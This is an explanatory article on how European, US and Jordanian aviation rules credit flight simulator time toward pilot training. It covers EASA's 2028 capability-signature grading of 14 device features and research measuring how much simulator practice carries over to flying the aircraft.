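Level D still has an advantage over Level C in zero flight time training, the most generous credit that authorities give. Jordan requires 1,000 fewer flight hours or 150 fewer route sectors to enter a course in a Level D simulator than in a Level C simulator.

Suppose a Jordanian airline has a first officer with 800 hours and 200 sectors, enough to take the course in a Level D simulator but not in a Level C one. If the airline has only a Level C simulator, it must either wait until he has more experience or pay for training flights in an aircraft without passengers. An airline that hires many pilots with a few hundred hours on jets could recover part of the price of a better simulator by avoiding these delays and flights. The thresholds are round numbers and look more like a regulator's judgment than a measurement of how much experience a better simulator can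 replace.

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a co-pilot outside the airlines who does all the training for a first qualification on an aircraft type in a simulator must still make one takeoff and one landing in the aircraft. This requirement is the same at every simulator level. It does not apply if the pilot also completes a formal check under the rules for airlines, charter operators or similar organisations.

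### The European rules until 2028

According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026), a training device's type and level have determined how far it can replace the aircraft since the EU's present pilot-licensing regulation began to apply. The new regulation will change this system from 30 April 2028. Until then, a type-rating course for a multi-pilot aeroplane must include at least 16 hours in a full flight simulator, a minimum that the reform relaxes.

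European rules also reserve some exercises for full flight simulators. The 2026 regulation contains a revised list of exercises for multi-pilot aeroplanes, which takes effect in 2028 and still reserves these:

| Exercise | Device rule |
|---|---|
| Engine failure between V1, the speed beyond which the crew must continue the takeoff, and V2, the safe climbing speed on the remaining engines | Compulsory in the test or check, and only in an FFS |
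| Mach buffet and other unusual flight characteristics of the type | Test or check only in an FFS |
| Wind shear during takeoff or landing | Test or check only in an FFS |
| A warning of a possible collision with another aircraft | Test or check only in an FFS |
| Recovery from stalls and from extreme nose-high or nose-low attitudes | Training only in an FFS qualified for the task |
| Landing with a jammed horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail | Test or check only in an FFS |
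| Landing with two engines out, on aeroplanes with three or four engines | Compulsory in the skill test, and only in an FFS |

The argument for a fixed minimum is stronger because crews may not practise any of these exercises in a real aeroplane. If a simulator teaches a slightly wrong landing technique, the supervising captain can correct it during the pilot's first flights in service, but a pilot taught the wrong response to wind shear may not find out until she meets wind shear with passengers aboard.

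A training organisation can use a Level C or D simulator to teach recovery from a full stall only if the authority has qualified that simulator under special evaluation requirements or the latest standard. An instructor planning the session would therefore have to check more than the level on the certificate.

Levels will remain part of European training in 2028. The Commission is changing the rules for type ratings and airlines' recurrent training, but its requirements for other training will still refer to types and levels, with an equivalence table for newly graded devices.

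### One evaluation for two authorities

A US training company that sells simulator time to European airlines needs both the FAA and EASA to accept its simulators. Each authority used to do its own evaluations, so the company had to prepare the same simulator for two sets of inspectors and lose training time to both.

To end this duplication, the EU and US agreed in 2020 to accept each other's findings on full flight simulators. They signed the agreement on 19 November as an annex to their wider agreement on civil aviation safety. EASA says companies can pass the savings on to the airlines that send them pilots, but it does not estimate the savings.

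The annex is good evidence that a shared scale reduces duplicate work. It covers full flight simulators, which both systems rate from Level A to Level D using similar tests, but not flight training devices, for which the two scales differ. The FAA had also amended Part 60 to bring it closer to international standards.

The matching letters were probably not enough on their own, since each authority also has to trust the other's inspectors and tests. Two authorities that graded the same 14 features in the same way could presumably reach a similar agreement. From 30 April 2028, new European certificates will list feature grades while American certificates still show a letter, and the two sides will then find out how much their agreement depends on sharing a scale.

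### Proposals for US flight schools

Many American pilots learn at schools that the FAA certifies under Part 141, which sets a curriculum for each course. *Appendix C to Part 141* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires at least 35 hours of instrument training for a first instrument rating. A student can do up to 50 percent of those hours in a full flight simulator, 40 percent in a flight training device or an advanced aviation training device (ATD), and 25 percent in a basic ATD. The US system may soon get another category of device.

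On 1 April 2026 the NFTA sent the FAA a 471-page report on modernising Part 141, after a year of public meetings. It recommends a new device, the enhanced advanced ATD, with a 210-degree outside view and a flight deck laid out like that of a specific aircraft model. The NFTA considers its training value roughly equal to that of a Level 5 flight training device. Redbird gives the proposed limits as a share of the required flight training hours:

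| Device | Private pilot | Instrument rating | Commercial pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ATD | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| Advanced ATD | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| Enhanced advanced ATD | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Virtual, augmented and mixed-reality devices would also become a formal category, with credit of about 10 percent toward a private certificate and 15 percent toward an instrument rating.

For the instrument rating, the limits for basic and advanced ATDs would stay the same. The new device would raise the maximum from 14 hours in an advanced ATD to 21, more than a student can now count in a full flight simulator. The NFTA supports the higher limits with studies of how well simulator practice carries over to the aircraft.

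Another recommendation would let instructors count the hours they spend teaching in a flight training device toward an airline transport pilot certificate, which they cannot do at present. Two hours of teaching would count as one hour of experience, up to the existing limit of 100 credited hours.

The FAA (2026) asked for public comments on the report by 11 May 2026 but described it as an industry proposal, not part of a rulemaking. To change the rules, the agency would still have to decide which ideas to pursue, publish a proposed rule, take comments on it and issue a final rule. Redbird, which sells the devices that would benefit, expects this to take years.

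The NFTA's proposal for fixing uneven local approvals is also a fixed standard. A single national office would decide which tasks a device could be credited for, and the decision would apply to every school with the same configuration. But the proposal also shows how slowly a fixed scale adapts to new hardware. Redbird traces the structure of the current Part 141 credit rules to 1997. The FAA last raised the limits for ATDs in 2016, and a school that buys a much better advanced ATD today can still credit no more than 40 percent of the instrument course to it.

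## The case for grading each feature separately

EASA makes much the same complaint about Europe's levels as American flight schools make about the limits on their training devices. In its *Update of the flight simulation training device requirements* (2025), the formal opinion behind the new EU rules, the agency called the system of types and levels rigid. It argued that training organisations can't learn enough about what a device can do from its level, and that levels aren't clearly linked to what pilots need from the device in a particular exercise.

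Suppose a manufacturer builds an A320 trainer with an exact flight deck, working aircraft systems and a wide outside view, but no motion platform. The trainer cannot qualify as a full flight simulator, so time in it doesn't count towards the 16 hours of full flight simulator training that a European type-rating course must include. Yet a crew could spend some of those hours dealing with a fuel fault in cruise, when a motion platform would barely move. EASA wants to let training organisations get credit for doing such an exercise in the simpler device.

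### From ICAO guidance to EU law

ICAO's Doc 9625 recommends that authorities judge a device by giving each of its features a fidelity level. The European Commission cites this guidance among its reasons for changing the law.

EASA's first proposal, in 2020, listed 12 features and covered only aeroplanes. It would have given each device a set of feature grades as well as a type and level. The public consultation produced 1,488 comments, and EASA substantially rewrote the plan. After more workshops and consultations in 2023 and 2024, it sent its opinion to the Commission, which adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/781 on 8 April 2026. EASA published the matching technical specifications, *CS-FSTD* (2026), on 15 July. Both will apply from the same date in 2028.

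The regulation introduces the capability signature, a list of 14 features on the device's certificate, each graded none, generic, representative or specific.

### The 14 features

EASA's *Draft Certification Specifications for Flight Simulation Training Devices (CS-FSTD)* (2025) sorts the features into three groups and defines each one.

| Group | Feature | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Flight deck layout and structure | Enclosure, panels, instruments and seats |
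| | Flight control forces and hardware | How the controls look, how far they travel and how they feel |
| | Flight control systems operation | Movement of the control surfaces, protection functions and related messages |
| | Aircraft systems | Fuel, hydraulics, autopilot, warnings and others, and how they affect one another |
| | Performance and handling on ground | Acceleration, braking, turning and the effects of wind |
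| | Performance and handling in ground effect | Flight within about one wingspan of the ground |
| | Performance and handling out of ground effect | Flight above that height |
| Cues | Sound | Noise from the airflow, engines, runway and weather |
| | Vibration | Buffet and shaking |
| | Motion | The accelerations that the pilot feels |
| | Visual | Type and width of the image outside the windows |
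| Environment | Navigation | Radio beacons and satellite signals |
| | Atmosphere and weather | Anything from air temperature to a full thunderstorm |
| | Operating sites and terrain | Airports, other landing areas and the landscape |

EASA drew some of these boundaries so that a device could earn credit for what it does well. A trainer with touchscreens in place of real controls cannot get the highest grade for control forces and hardware, because the pilot feels no resistance. It can still get the highest grade for control systems operation and earn credit for tasks that depend on that feature. EASA also split the flight model into three parts, because a device may reproduce cruise flight well and landings badly.

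### What the grades mean

The regulation defines the grades only briefly. "Specific" is the highest level of fidelity for a feature, "representative" the intermediate one and "generic" the lowest. "None" means that the feature is missing or unavailable for training, or that it is present but not required, in which case it must not distract from the other features.

EASA's draft gives a fuller account, and the meaning changes from one group to the next.

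| Group | Specific | Representative | Generic | How the authority checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Matches one type and variant, using data for that variant | Characteristic of one type, using data that may come from different variants | Characteristic of a class or group of aircraft | Measured tests, with a wider choice of data for generic |
| Cues | The most realistic cues | Intermediate | Only the essential cues | Measured tests, using flight-test data for specific where applicable |
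| Environment | Reproduces named real places | Characteristic of the real world | A simple model of the main elements | Evaluators' judgment |

To get a specific grade for out-of-ground-effect handling, an A320 simulator must pass measured tests against data for its exact variant. To get one for terrain, it must satisfy evaluators that its airports resemble the real ones. Both grades appear on the certificate as S, so a reader has to know which group a feature belongs to before judging how much evidence an S represents.

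The certificate helps somewhat by naming the simulated aircraft beside most of the grades. The authority enters the make, model and series for a specific grade, and only the make and model for a representative grade. For a generic grade, it describes a group of aircraft by category, engine configuration and, where relevant, wake turbulence category, which reflects how strongly an aircraft disturbs the air behind it.

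### Meeting the requirement on every feature

A device satisfies a required signature only if its grade on each of the 14 features meets or exceeds the required grade, so a strong feature cannot make up for a weak one. A simulator with specific grades on 13 features and a generic grade for motion does not count as Level C, because Level C requires specific motion.

The Commission applies this rule in a table that translates the old types and levels into signatures. Here is the aeroplane version, without its row for interim Level C simulators. FNPT II devices equipped to train two pilots to work as a crew have the same grades as ordinary ones.

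| Feature | FNPT I | FNPT II | FTD 2 | Equivalent to Level B | FFS Level C | FFS Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight deck layout | G | G | S | S | S | S |
| Control forces and hardware | G | G | R | R | S | S |
| Control systems operation | G | G | S | S | S | S |
| Aircraft systems | N | G | S | S | S | S |
| Handling on ground | N | G | N | R | S | S |
| Handling in ground effect | N | G | G | R | S | S |
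| Handling out of ground effect | G | G | G | R | S | S |
| Sound | N | G | G | G | R | S |
| Vibration | N | N | N | R | R | S |
| Motion | N | N | N | R | S | S |
| Outside view | N | G | N | G | R | S |
| Navigation | R | R | S | S | S | S |
| Weather | N | G | N | G | S | S |
| Sites and terrain | N | G | N | G | S | S |

(N = none, G = generic, R = representative, S = specific)

The FTD 2 has higher grades than the FNPT II on flight deck layout, control forces, control operation, aircraft systems and navigation. The FNPT II has higher grades on ground handling, outside view, weather and terrain. They tie on the other five features. An FTD 2 suits a pilot learning where the A320's fuel controls are, and an FNPT II lets a student taxi and see a runway. Under the rule, neither can replace the other. A single scale would have to rank one above the other or leave them unranked.

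From Level B to Level D, each level of full flight simulator matches or exceeds the one below it on every feature. Level D has the same grades as Level C on 11 features and higher grades for sound, vibration and the outside view.

Only one of the 15 possible pairs among the six columns, the FTD 2 and FNPT II, cannot be ranked. The table therefore weakly supports the claim that levels misdescribe the devices already in use. The case for the signature is stronger for devices that fall between the columns, such as the A320 trainer without motion.

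EASA's opinion describes devices that hold two qualifications, such as FTD 2 and FNPT II, because neither one covers everything the device can do. If the owner opts into the new system, the authority merges the two certificates. If both qualifications meet recent enough standards, it can take the higher grade for each feature. The merged certificate would then list the FTD 2's grades for the flight deck and systems and the FNPT II's grade for the outside view.

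The grades alone cannot quite replace a level, however. When a rule refers to a type or level, a device with a signature must also have tactile hardware. For manual flying exercises, the forces on its main controls must change with the flight conditions, unless the device ranks below an FNPT II. A device that relied entirely on touchscreens would presumably fail the hardware requirement whatever its other grades, so it could earn credit only in courses designed around the signature.

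### Matching a task to a device

Such courses use a method EASA calls task-to-tool. The training organisation starts with an exercise, works out which features the pilot needs to learn it and how good each must be, then looks for a device that meets or exceeds those grades. EASA supplies a training matrix with the minimum signature for each task in a type-rating course.

The 737 first officer who is moving to the A320 has to practise a hydraulic failure in cruise. She must recognise the warning, follow the checklist and keep the aircraft on its course. The required grades below are illustrative and do not come from EASA's matrix, but the device grades are the Commission's.

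| Feature needed | Illustrative requirement | FNPT II | FTD 2 | FFS Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight deck layout | R | **G** | S | S |
| Control forces and hardware | G | G | R | S |
| Control systems operation | R | **G** | S | S |
| Aircraft systems | S | **G** | S | S |
| Handling out of ground effect | G | G | G | S |
| Sound | G | G | G | R |
| Navigation | R | R | S | S |
| The other seven features | N | Meets | Meets | Meets |
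| Result | | Fails on three | Suitable | Suitable |

The FTD 2 has no outside view or motion and cannot simulate handling on the ground, but this exercise needs none of those. The airline could train her in the FTD 2 and keep the Level C simulator free. The FTD 2 would be unsuitable for practicing a landing with the flaps only partly extended, because she would need to see a runway and have a realistic touchdown.

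According to afm.aero's *EASA's 2028 FSTD Rules Create New Course-Design Options for ATOs* (2026), EASA's final guidance adds a second threshold by setting separate requirements for "Training" and "Training to Proficiency", and the pilot must complete each task in a device that meets the "Training to Proficiency" requirements. Where the "Training" requirements are lower, she could learn the checklist for a flap failure in a simpler device and then finish the exercise in a full flight simulator.

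The method does not apply to some exercises. Wind shear tests and others that the EU reserves for a full flight simulator still require one, with a signature equivalent to Level C or D. EASA also refused a request to let recently active pilots of complex single-pilot aeroplanes take proficiency checks in lesser devices. It said they must use a full flight simulator when one is available and accessible.

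### Fewer than 16 hours

The 16 hours in a full flight simulator are part of a minimum of 32 hours in qualified devices. An organisation that designs its course by task-to-tool may go below 16 if it follows a formal course-design process and shows that every task ends in a suitable device. A course that uses devices under their old types and levels must keep the 16 hours.

EASA's preliminary case studies suggested that some organisations could cut their full flight simulator time by up to 20 percent "compared with the current baseline for FSTD training time". It is unclear which baseline this means. If it is all 32 hours, a 20 percent cut is 6.4 hours, and the pilot would spend 9.6 hours in the full flight simulator. If it is the 16-hour minimum, the cut is 3.2 hours, and she would spend 12.8. EASA did not state in its opinion how many organisations took part.

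According to afm.aero, EASA has not cut simulator training across the board, because an organisation has to justify each task it moves. But training companies have a commercial reason to move as many tasks as they can, so the grades the matrix requires have to be right.

### Existing devices and existing rules

A device that first qualifies under the new specifications will have a signature instead of a type or level. If the owner of an older device leaves it as it is, it becomes a "legacy" device and keeps its present uses in approved courses. The owner can also apply for a signature at any time, and the process depends on the device.

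| Existing device | How it can get a signature |
|---|---|
| FFS, FTD 2, FTD 3 or FNPT qualified under a recent enough standard | Assigned from a table without a new evaluation, or earned in a full evaluation |
| The same devices qualified under an older standard | Assigned after an evaluation against one of the recent enough standards, or earned in a full evaluation |
| FTD 1 | Full evaluation only |
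| Device qualified under special conditions, such as those for virtual-reality headsets | Full evaluation only |
| BITD | None; keeps its existing qualification |

The assigned signature is quick, but it only restates the old level in 14 letters. Every Level C aeroplane simulator that takes this route gets a representative grade for its outside view, however good its display. An owner who wants the certificate to show a better display must have the device evaluated under the new specifications. If most owners choose the assigned route, as EASA expects many to do, the new certificates will tell airlines little about how older simulators differ.

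Level D aeroplane simulators get 14 specific grades, but those without the separate qualification for recovery from stalls and extreme attitudes will have a restriction on their certificates.

Owners of older Level A and B full flight simulators may do better not to opt in. EASA has said that once a device has a signature, it will satisfy a rule that requires a full flight simulator only if it is equivalent to Level C or D. Level A and B simulators can instead continue as legacy devices.

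Other pilot courses will keep using levels because EASA has written training matrices only for type ratings. A school can use a device with a signature for a first licence or an instrument rating if the device meets or exceeds the relevant column of the equivalence table. Airlines may use task-to-tool for recurrent training, where pilots regularly refresh their skills.

### The work for training organisations

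Task-to-tool is voluntary, but a new rule requires organisations to write an equipment specification list for almost every device they operate. The list sets out the device's installed equipment, capabilities and qualification history. The deadline is 30 April 2029, or earlier if the organisation wants to use the device in a new or amended course. EASA expects the work to take 3 to 8 hours per device. Only BITDs are exempt, and the EU has fewer than ten of them.

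The equipment list is necessary because two devices can have the same signature but different capabilities. An authority may also give aircraft systems the highest grade when only some of them deserve it, and mark the letter with an asterisk. The instructor would then have to check the equipment list to see whether the hydraulics are specific or generic. The signature gives more detail than a level, but it is still a summary, and the new rules require organisations to consult the equipment list before choosing a device.

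An organisation that adopts task-to-tool has extra work to do. It must map each exercise to the required grades, obtain the signature and equipment list for every simulator it uses, revise its manuals and get its authority's approval. If it rents simulators from another company, afm.aero advises it to check that the owner's procedures for changing a simulator will keep its own course documents accurate. EASA acknowledges these costs but does not estimate them. A large airline could spread them over hundreds of pilots, while a small school with a single A320 course might reasonably keep its old programme.

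Device operators must also report yearly figures on each device's performance and use. When EASA consulted on the draft guidance, several commenters wanted the proposed measures completely revised. EASA (2026) settled on a minimum list of measures that organisations can add to. It also dropped a plan to require technical inspectors to have an aviation engineering degree or equivalent, after commenters said that many inspectors had learned the job as aircraft technicians.

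### Objections and replies

EASA accepted many of the objections to its 2020 proposal and based several features of the final rules on them. It does not say how many of the 1,488 comments supported each point.

| Objection | EASA's reply |
|---|---|
| A device with both a signature and a level would be misleading and could cause disputes | Accepted: new devices have only a signature |
| The 12 features overlapped | Accepted: 14 redrawn features |
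| The rules for existing devices were unclear | Accepted: a voluntary transition |
| The training matrices were too restrictive and ignored helicopters | Accepted: new aeroplane matrices, and one for helicopters |
| Simulated air traffic control should be a feature | Refused: no rule requires its use in training, though the specifications set standards for it |
| FTD 1 devices should have an equivalent signature | Refused: they vary too much |

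The last refusal shows that a level can leave out which systems a device simulates accurately. An FTD 1 needs only one system, instrument or piece of equipment specific to its aircraft. One might have an accurate fuel panel and another an accurate autopilot, so no single set of 14 grades could describe both. EASA added that any common signature would fall below the minimum for every task in the matrices.

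Some commenters wanted organisations to match devices to competencies, such as managing workload or communicating with the other pilot, instead of to individual tasks. EASA answered that minimum grades for a task do not prevent an organisation from training and assessing pilots by competency. That is true, but the minimum grades still come from an analysis of tasks.

Others asked why they should trust the matrices. EASA replied that training experts had each analysed every task independently. It then combined their answers, discussed the conflicts and repeated the process several times. It also checked that the grades were technically sufficient, and tried out the course-design method with training organisations and airlines. Starting with independent judgments is sensible, because a group that begins by discussing can easily settle on the view of its most senior member. But the grades remain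 expert judgments about what a pilot needs, and EASA's opinion reports no comparison of how well pilots flew after training in devices with different signatures.

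## The case for crediting measured learning

Many training researchers would start with a comparison missing from EASA's opinion. They would train one group of pilots in a device and another only in the aircraft, then count the aircraft hours each group needed to reach the same standard. The device would earn credit for the hours it saved, however closely it resembled the aircraft, so a desktop trainer that saved five hours would earn more than a full flight simulator that saved three.

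Researchers call this carry-over from device to aircraft "transfer of training." Thurman and Dunlap's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Simulator-Based Training* describes two easier ways to evaluate a simulator: asking users what they think of it and measuring how much trainees improve in it. Neither shows that pilots will fly the aircraft better, since a trainee can improve just by getting used to the simulator's quirks.

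### Measuring the saving

Suppose students need an average of 10 aircraft hours to learn a set of manoeuvres without a simulator. They need 7 if they first spend 5 hours in a simulator, and 6 if they first spend 10. Researchers can express the saving in three ways:

- Percent transfer is the share of aircraft time saved. It is the hours saved divided by the hours needed without the simulator, times 100.
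- The transfer effectiveness ratio is the aircraft hours saved divided by the simulator hours spent.
- The incremental transfer effectiveness ratio is the extra aircraft hours saved by an extra block of simulator time, divided by the length of that block.

| Simulator hours | Aircraft hours | Percent transfer | Ratio | Incremental ratio | Total cost, in aircraft hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | | | 10 |
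| 5 | 7 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 9 |

The last column assumes that a simulator hour costs 0.3 times as much as an aircraft hour, so five simulator hours cost as much as 1.5 aircraft hours. The first five simulator hours save 3 aircraft hours, but the next five save only 1, so a school that pays for those next five loses the cost of half an aircraft hour per student.

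The school should stop when the incremental ratio falls to the relative price of a simulator hour, which is 0.3. It can't find that point from percent transfer, which ignores the time spent in the simulator and keeps rising. It can't find it from the ordinary ratio either. At 10 simulator hours that ratio is 0.4, which is above 0.3, but this only means that 10 simulator hours are better than none.

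An authority could use the same figures to set credit, counting 5 simulator hours as 3 aircraft hours and 10 as 4. The American rules for an instrument rating instead count each simulator hour as a full hour up to a limit, as if each one replaced an aircraft hour below the limit and none above it.

### Diminishing returns

Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured these ratios in a private pilot course at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned beginners to spend 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link GAT-1, a ground trainer for light aircraft. The students did the rest of their training in a Piper Cherokee, and their instructors chose what to practise in the trainer and when.

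The study compared how many hours students had flown when they passed the final flight check. An hour in the trainer cost $16 and an hour in the aircraft $22, both including the instructor. The course costs below are those prices multiplied by the average hours.

| Trainer hours | Students who passed | Aircraft hours to pass | Percent transfer | Ratio | Incremental ratio | Course cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
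| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.42 | | | | $999 |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.26 | 11% | 1.72 | 1.72 | $934 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.62 | 15% | 0.97 | 0.41 | $962 |
| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.93 | 16% | 0.68 | 0.17 | $1,010 |

In the first three hours, each hour in the trainer saved more than an hour in the aircraft, perhaps partly because students in a trainer don't have to taxi out and climb before they can practise. The last four hours saved about 40 minutes of flying in total. At these prices, a trainer hour has to save at least 16/22, or 0.73, of an aircraft hour to pay for itself, and Povenmire and Roscoe put the break-even point between the fourth and fifth hours. The school's normal course included 11 hours in the trainer, which by these figures cost slightly more than training without it.

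The first saving is better established than the later ones, because the later ones are small compared with the differences between students. The averages also include only students who passed, and the pass rate ranged from 59 percent in the 11-hour group to 93 percent in the 3-hour group. Povenmire and Roscoe calculated that differences in pass rate this large would arise by chance almost half the time. But if the trainer did affect who passed, the groups in the table are not quite comparable.

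Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated when each student reached a fixed standard on a scored flight test. The savings were almost the same, but the students varied so much that the differences between groups could easily have been due to chance. The researchers thought the first measure looked more reliable because the course schedule made the flight hours of the students who passed artificially similar. Fast learners needed about 25 hours just to cover the material, and slower ones took the check when the semester ended.

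### Personal computers for instrument training

If credit should depend on how much pilots learn, even a very cheap device should be able to earn some. In the 1990s, flight schools wanted to use personal computers for instrument training, in which pilots learn to fly without looking outside. The FAA, which until then had only opinions to go on, paid to test whether the computers deserved credit.

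For *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices*, Taylor, Lintern and colleagues (1997) built a trainer from flight simulation software, a 60-megahertz computer, a 20-inch monitor and flight controls. Such a system cost less than $10,000. They randomly assigned students in a two-semester course at the University of Illinois to learn either entirely in the aircraft or on the computer first. The computer group practised each new task on the computer until they met the standard, then had to meet the same standard in the aircraft.

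The table gives the average number of attempts students needed for some of the tasks. An instrument landing system (ILS) approach follows radio beams down to the runway. VOR and NDB approaches use two kinds of radio beacon, which give the pilot less help than an ILS does.

| Task | Attempts on the computer | Attempts in the aircraft afterwards | Attempts in the aircraft without the computer | Percent transfer | Ratio |
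|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep turns, new | 3.28 | 3.40 | 3.83 | 11% | 0.13 |
| ILS approach, new | 2.70 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 33% | 0.28 |
| ILS approach, reviewed in the next lesson | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 12% | 0.12 |
| VOR approach, new | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 20% | 0.25 |
| VOR approach, reviewed the next semester | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 15% | 0.17 |
| NDB approach, new | 2.36 | 1.54 | 1.95 | 21% | 0.17 |

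The differences for steep turns and for the early ILS review could easily be due to chance. The computer helped most when students were learning something new. Reviewing a task they had just mastered saved little, but reviewing the VOR approach after a break between semesters did help.

The choice of measure matters too. In the steep-turn lessons, the computer group needed almost as many attempts as the other students but finished in 0.95 aircraft hours, compared with 1.52 for the others. Taylor and colleagues assumed that the computer had also helped with parts of those lessons they had not scored separately.

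Over the whole course, the computer group averaged 47.4 hours in the aircraft and the other group 51.3, a difference of about 4 hours. The computer group spent more than 26 hours on the computer, so each computer hour saved only about 0.15 of an aircraft hour. That was still worthwhile on rental costs, which were $69 an hour for the aircraft and $5 for the computer. But if an instructor cost $20 an hour in both, a computer hour would cost 0.28 times as much as an aircraft hour, well above the 0.15 it saved.

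Taylor and colleagues suggested that a school could save the same 4 hours with about 11 hours on the computer by dropping the lessons where it had not helped. That would raise the ratio to about 0.35. However, they chose which lessons to drop after seeing the results, and some of the lessons they kept probably did well by chance, so a new group of students might save less.

The instructors who recorded when students met the standard also taught the course, so they presumably knew which students had used the computer. The check pilots who tested students at the end of each stage did not know this.

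The ratio is still in use. Guthridge (2025), in *Quantifying the Transfer Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Simulator Pre-Training Program*, applied it to 37 student pilots who practised in a simulator with AI-based guidance before starting their private pilot course. They needed fewer flight hours, ground training hours and calendar days to complete the training leading up to a first solo flight.

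### How a school uses the device

The same trainer can give different results from one experiment to the next. Povenmire and Roscoe had run a similar experiment with the GAT-1 in 1969, when students who spent 11 hours in it saved 11.0 aircraft hours on the scored standard. In 1972 they saved 7.2. The aircraft hours saved per trainer hour therefore fell from 1.0 to about 0.65. At 1972 prices, the trainer would pay for itself at the 1969 ratio but not at the 1972 ratio.

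Chance could explain the gap, but Povenmire and Roscoe thought the trainer had become less effective. In 1969 the trainer was new, and the instructors, most of them also new, were enthusiastic about it. By 1972 the instructors had lost patience with its frequent breakdowns. The 1969 course also ran in summer, while the later one began in autumn, when good weather encouraged instructors to fly and save the trainer for bad days. Many students therefore did much of their trainer practice after most of their flying lessons, when they had less left to learn.

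Salas, Bowers and Rhodenizer (1998), in *It is not how much you have but how you use it*, argued that the aviation industry as a whole relied too heavily on realistic simulators and misused simulation in teaching complex skills. An article in a 2011 book that Salas co-edited uses much of the same wording and spells out the mistaken assumptions. *A Simulating Discussion*, Flight Safety Foundation's review of the book, quotes three of them.

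One mistaken assumption is that simulation is all a trainee needs. According to the article, most of the money for training goes into building devices rather than finding out how people learn. Buyers often skip analyzing what trainees need because the analysis costs money and delays the purchase. Instead, they ask for a copy of the real equipment.

The paper also criticizes the assumption that more realism is always better. It recommends setting realism at the level needed to learn the particular tasks. This is close to EASA's task-to-tool method, so EASA's matrices address part of the complaint.

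The article also rejects the idea that a simulator is good if pilots like it, citing research that found no significant relationship between trainees' reactions to training and what they learn or how they perform later. Thurman and Dunlap describe the first simulator for a nuclear power plant, which opened in 1968. A government inspector tried it for a day, enjoyed himself, and pronounced it "good enough".

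The 1998 article is an argument rather than an experiment, meant to start a discussion between engineers and behavioural scientists. The FAA had already accepted part of that argument in its 1980 requirements for simulator instructors, but no rule gives an airline more credit for teaching well in a simulator than for teaching adequately.

### Physical and psychological fidelity

The tests for each qualification level measure physical fidelity, or how closely a device looks, feels, sounds and responds like the aircraft. Training researchers often care more about psychological fidelity, or how well the device gets pilots to notice, think and decide as they would in flight.

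A simulator's physical and psychological fidelity can differ. If a desktop computer shows the A320's hydraulic warnings in the right order and makes the pilot work through the checklist while she keeps track of the flight, it can have high psychological fidelity for that exercise despite its low physical fidelity. A Level D simulator has excellent physical fidelity, but if the pilot knows that an engine will fail on every takeoff, the exercise lacks surprise.

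According to Flight Safety Foundation, another study in the 2011 book makes a similar distinction. It found photorealistic simulation useful for rehearsing defined events with set roles and procedures, but of no particular advantage in preparing pilots for ambiguous situations under time pressure. Simpler simulations could teach crews to share information, divide work and step back to reconsider a plan.

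Such results don't justify training everyone on simple devices. *The Effect of Simulation Fidelity on Transfer of Training for Troubleshooting Professionals* (Doozandeh and Hedayati, 2022) combined 57 experiments in which a total of 1,481 people learned to find faults in electronic and mechanical systems. Devices with medium physical realism produced the most transfer overall, especially for beginners, and the least realistic devices produced the least. Realism above the medium level helped only trainees who were already highly skilled.

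That result seems to conflict with the rules that require a higher simulator level for less experienced pilots. The two are compatible if authorities want more realism for newcomers as a precaution, since newcomers have less experience to fall back on when the simulator is wrong. The evidence is also indirect, because finding a faulty component is different from landing an aircraft. Doozandeh and Hedayati also had to sort both realism and transfer into low, medium and high because the original studies measured them in incompatible ways.

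### Negative transfer

Practice in a simulator can also make a pilot worse at flying the aircraft, an effect researchers call negative transfer. If a simulator's brakes work better on a wet runway than the aircraft's do, a pilot who trains in it may learn to brake too late.

All three measures fall below zero when students who practised on the computer need more time in the aircraft than those who did not. In one of the last review lessons in the study by Taylor and colleagues, students who had practised on the computer needed 2.49 hours in the aircraft, and the others needed 2.14. Percent transfer was −16 percent and the ratio was −0.31. The researchers attributed this and the other negative results to chance because none was statistically significant. They are probably right, since students in the review lessons were already near the standard and had little room to improve. But with 37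 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a small harmful effect.

A positive average can also hide negative transfer. A device might save four hours over a course while teaching one bad habit that shows up only on a wet runway. To find that habit, researchers would have to test wet-runway handling separately in the aircraft.

### The regulators' difficulty

An authority that based credit on transfer would need a study for each device and probably for each course, and these studies are slow. Taylor and colleagues needed students from four semesters and a summer session to evaluate one computer trainer at one school. The FAA oversees more than a thousand devices, and a manufacturer can change a device's software several times during a study.

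Small studies often can't settle whether a training device works. In Olson and Austin's study, beginners who spent about three hours on a personal-computer trainer did better than a control group on every measure, but with only 28 students the statistical tests were inconclusive. *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of a Flight Training Device (FTD)* (Taylor, Talleur and colleagues, 2005) compared a flight training device, a personal-computer trainer and an aircraft. Both devices appeared to work, but there were too few students to show it convincingly.

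Povenmire and Roscoe's last block of trainer time saved 0.69 hours. Given how much their students varied, a standard calculation suggests that a study would need about 750 successful students in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a saving that small. The school taught about 200 beginners a year and roughly three-quarters passed, so such a study would have taken about ten years. An authority setting a credit limit needs to know the value of the last few trainer hours, which is the hardest to measure because each added hour saves less.

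In *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, Rantanen and Talleur reviewed 19 studies spanning 56 years and found it hard to draw clear conclusions about the best use of these trainers. They blamed the many other factors that affect flight training and the difficulty of doing sound research on it.

FAA rules discourage better studies of simulator training. Thurman and Dunlap found no evaluation of such training published by the commercial aviation industry, although they knew of many by government and university laboratories. They suggested that airlines may see little need for these studies because the FAA already requires simulators in many training programmes. Minimum flight hours also limit what a study can find and what a school can gain from it. In the Illinois experiment of 1972, students who passed the final check early had to keep flying until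 they reached the FAA's minimum.

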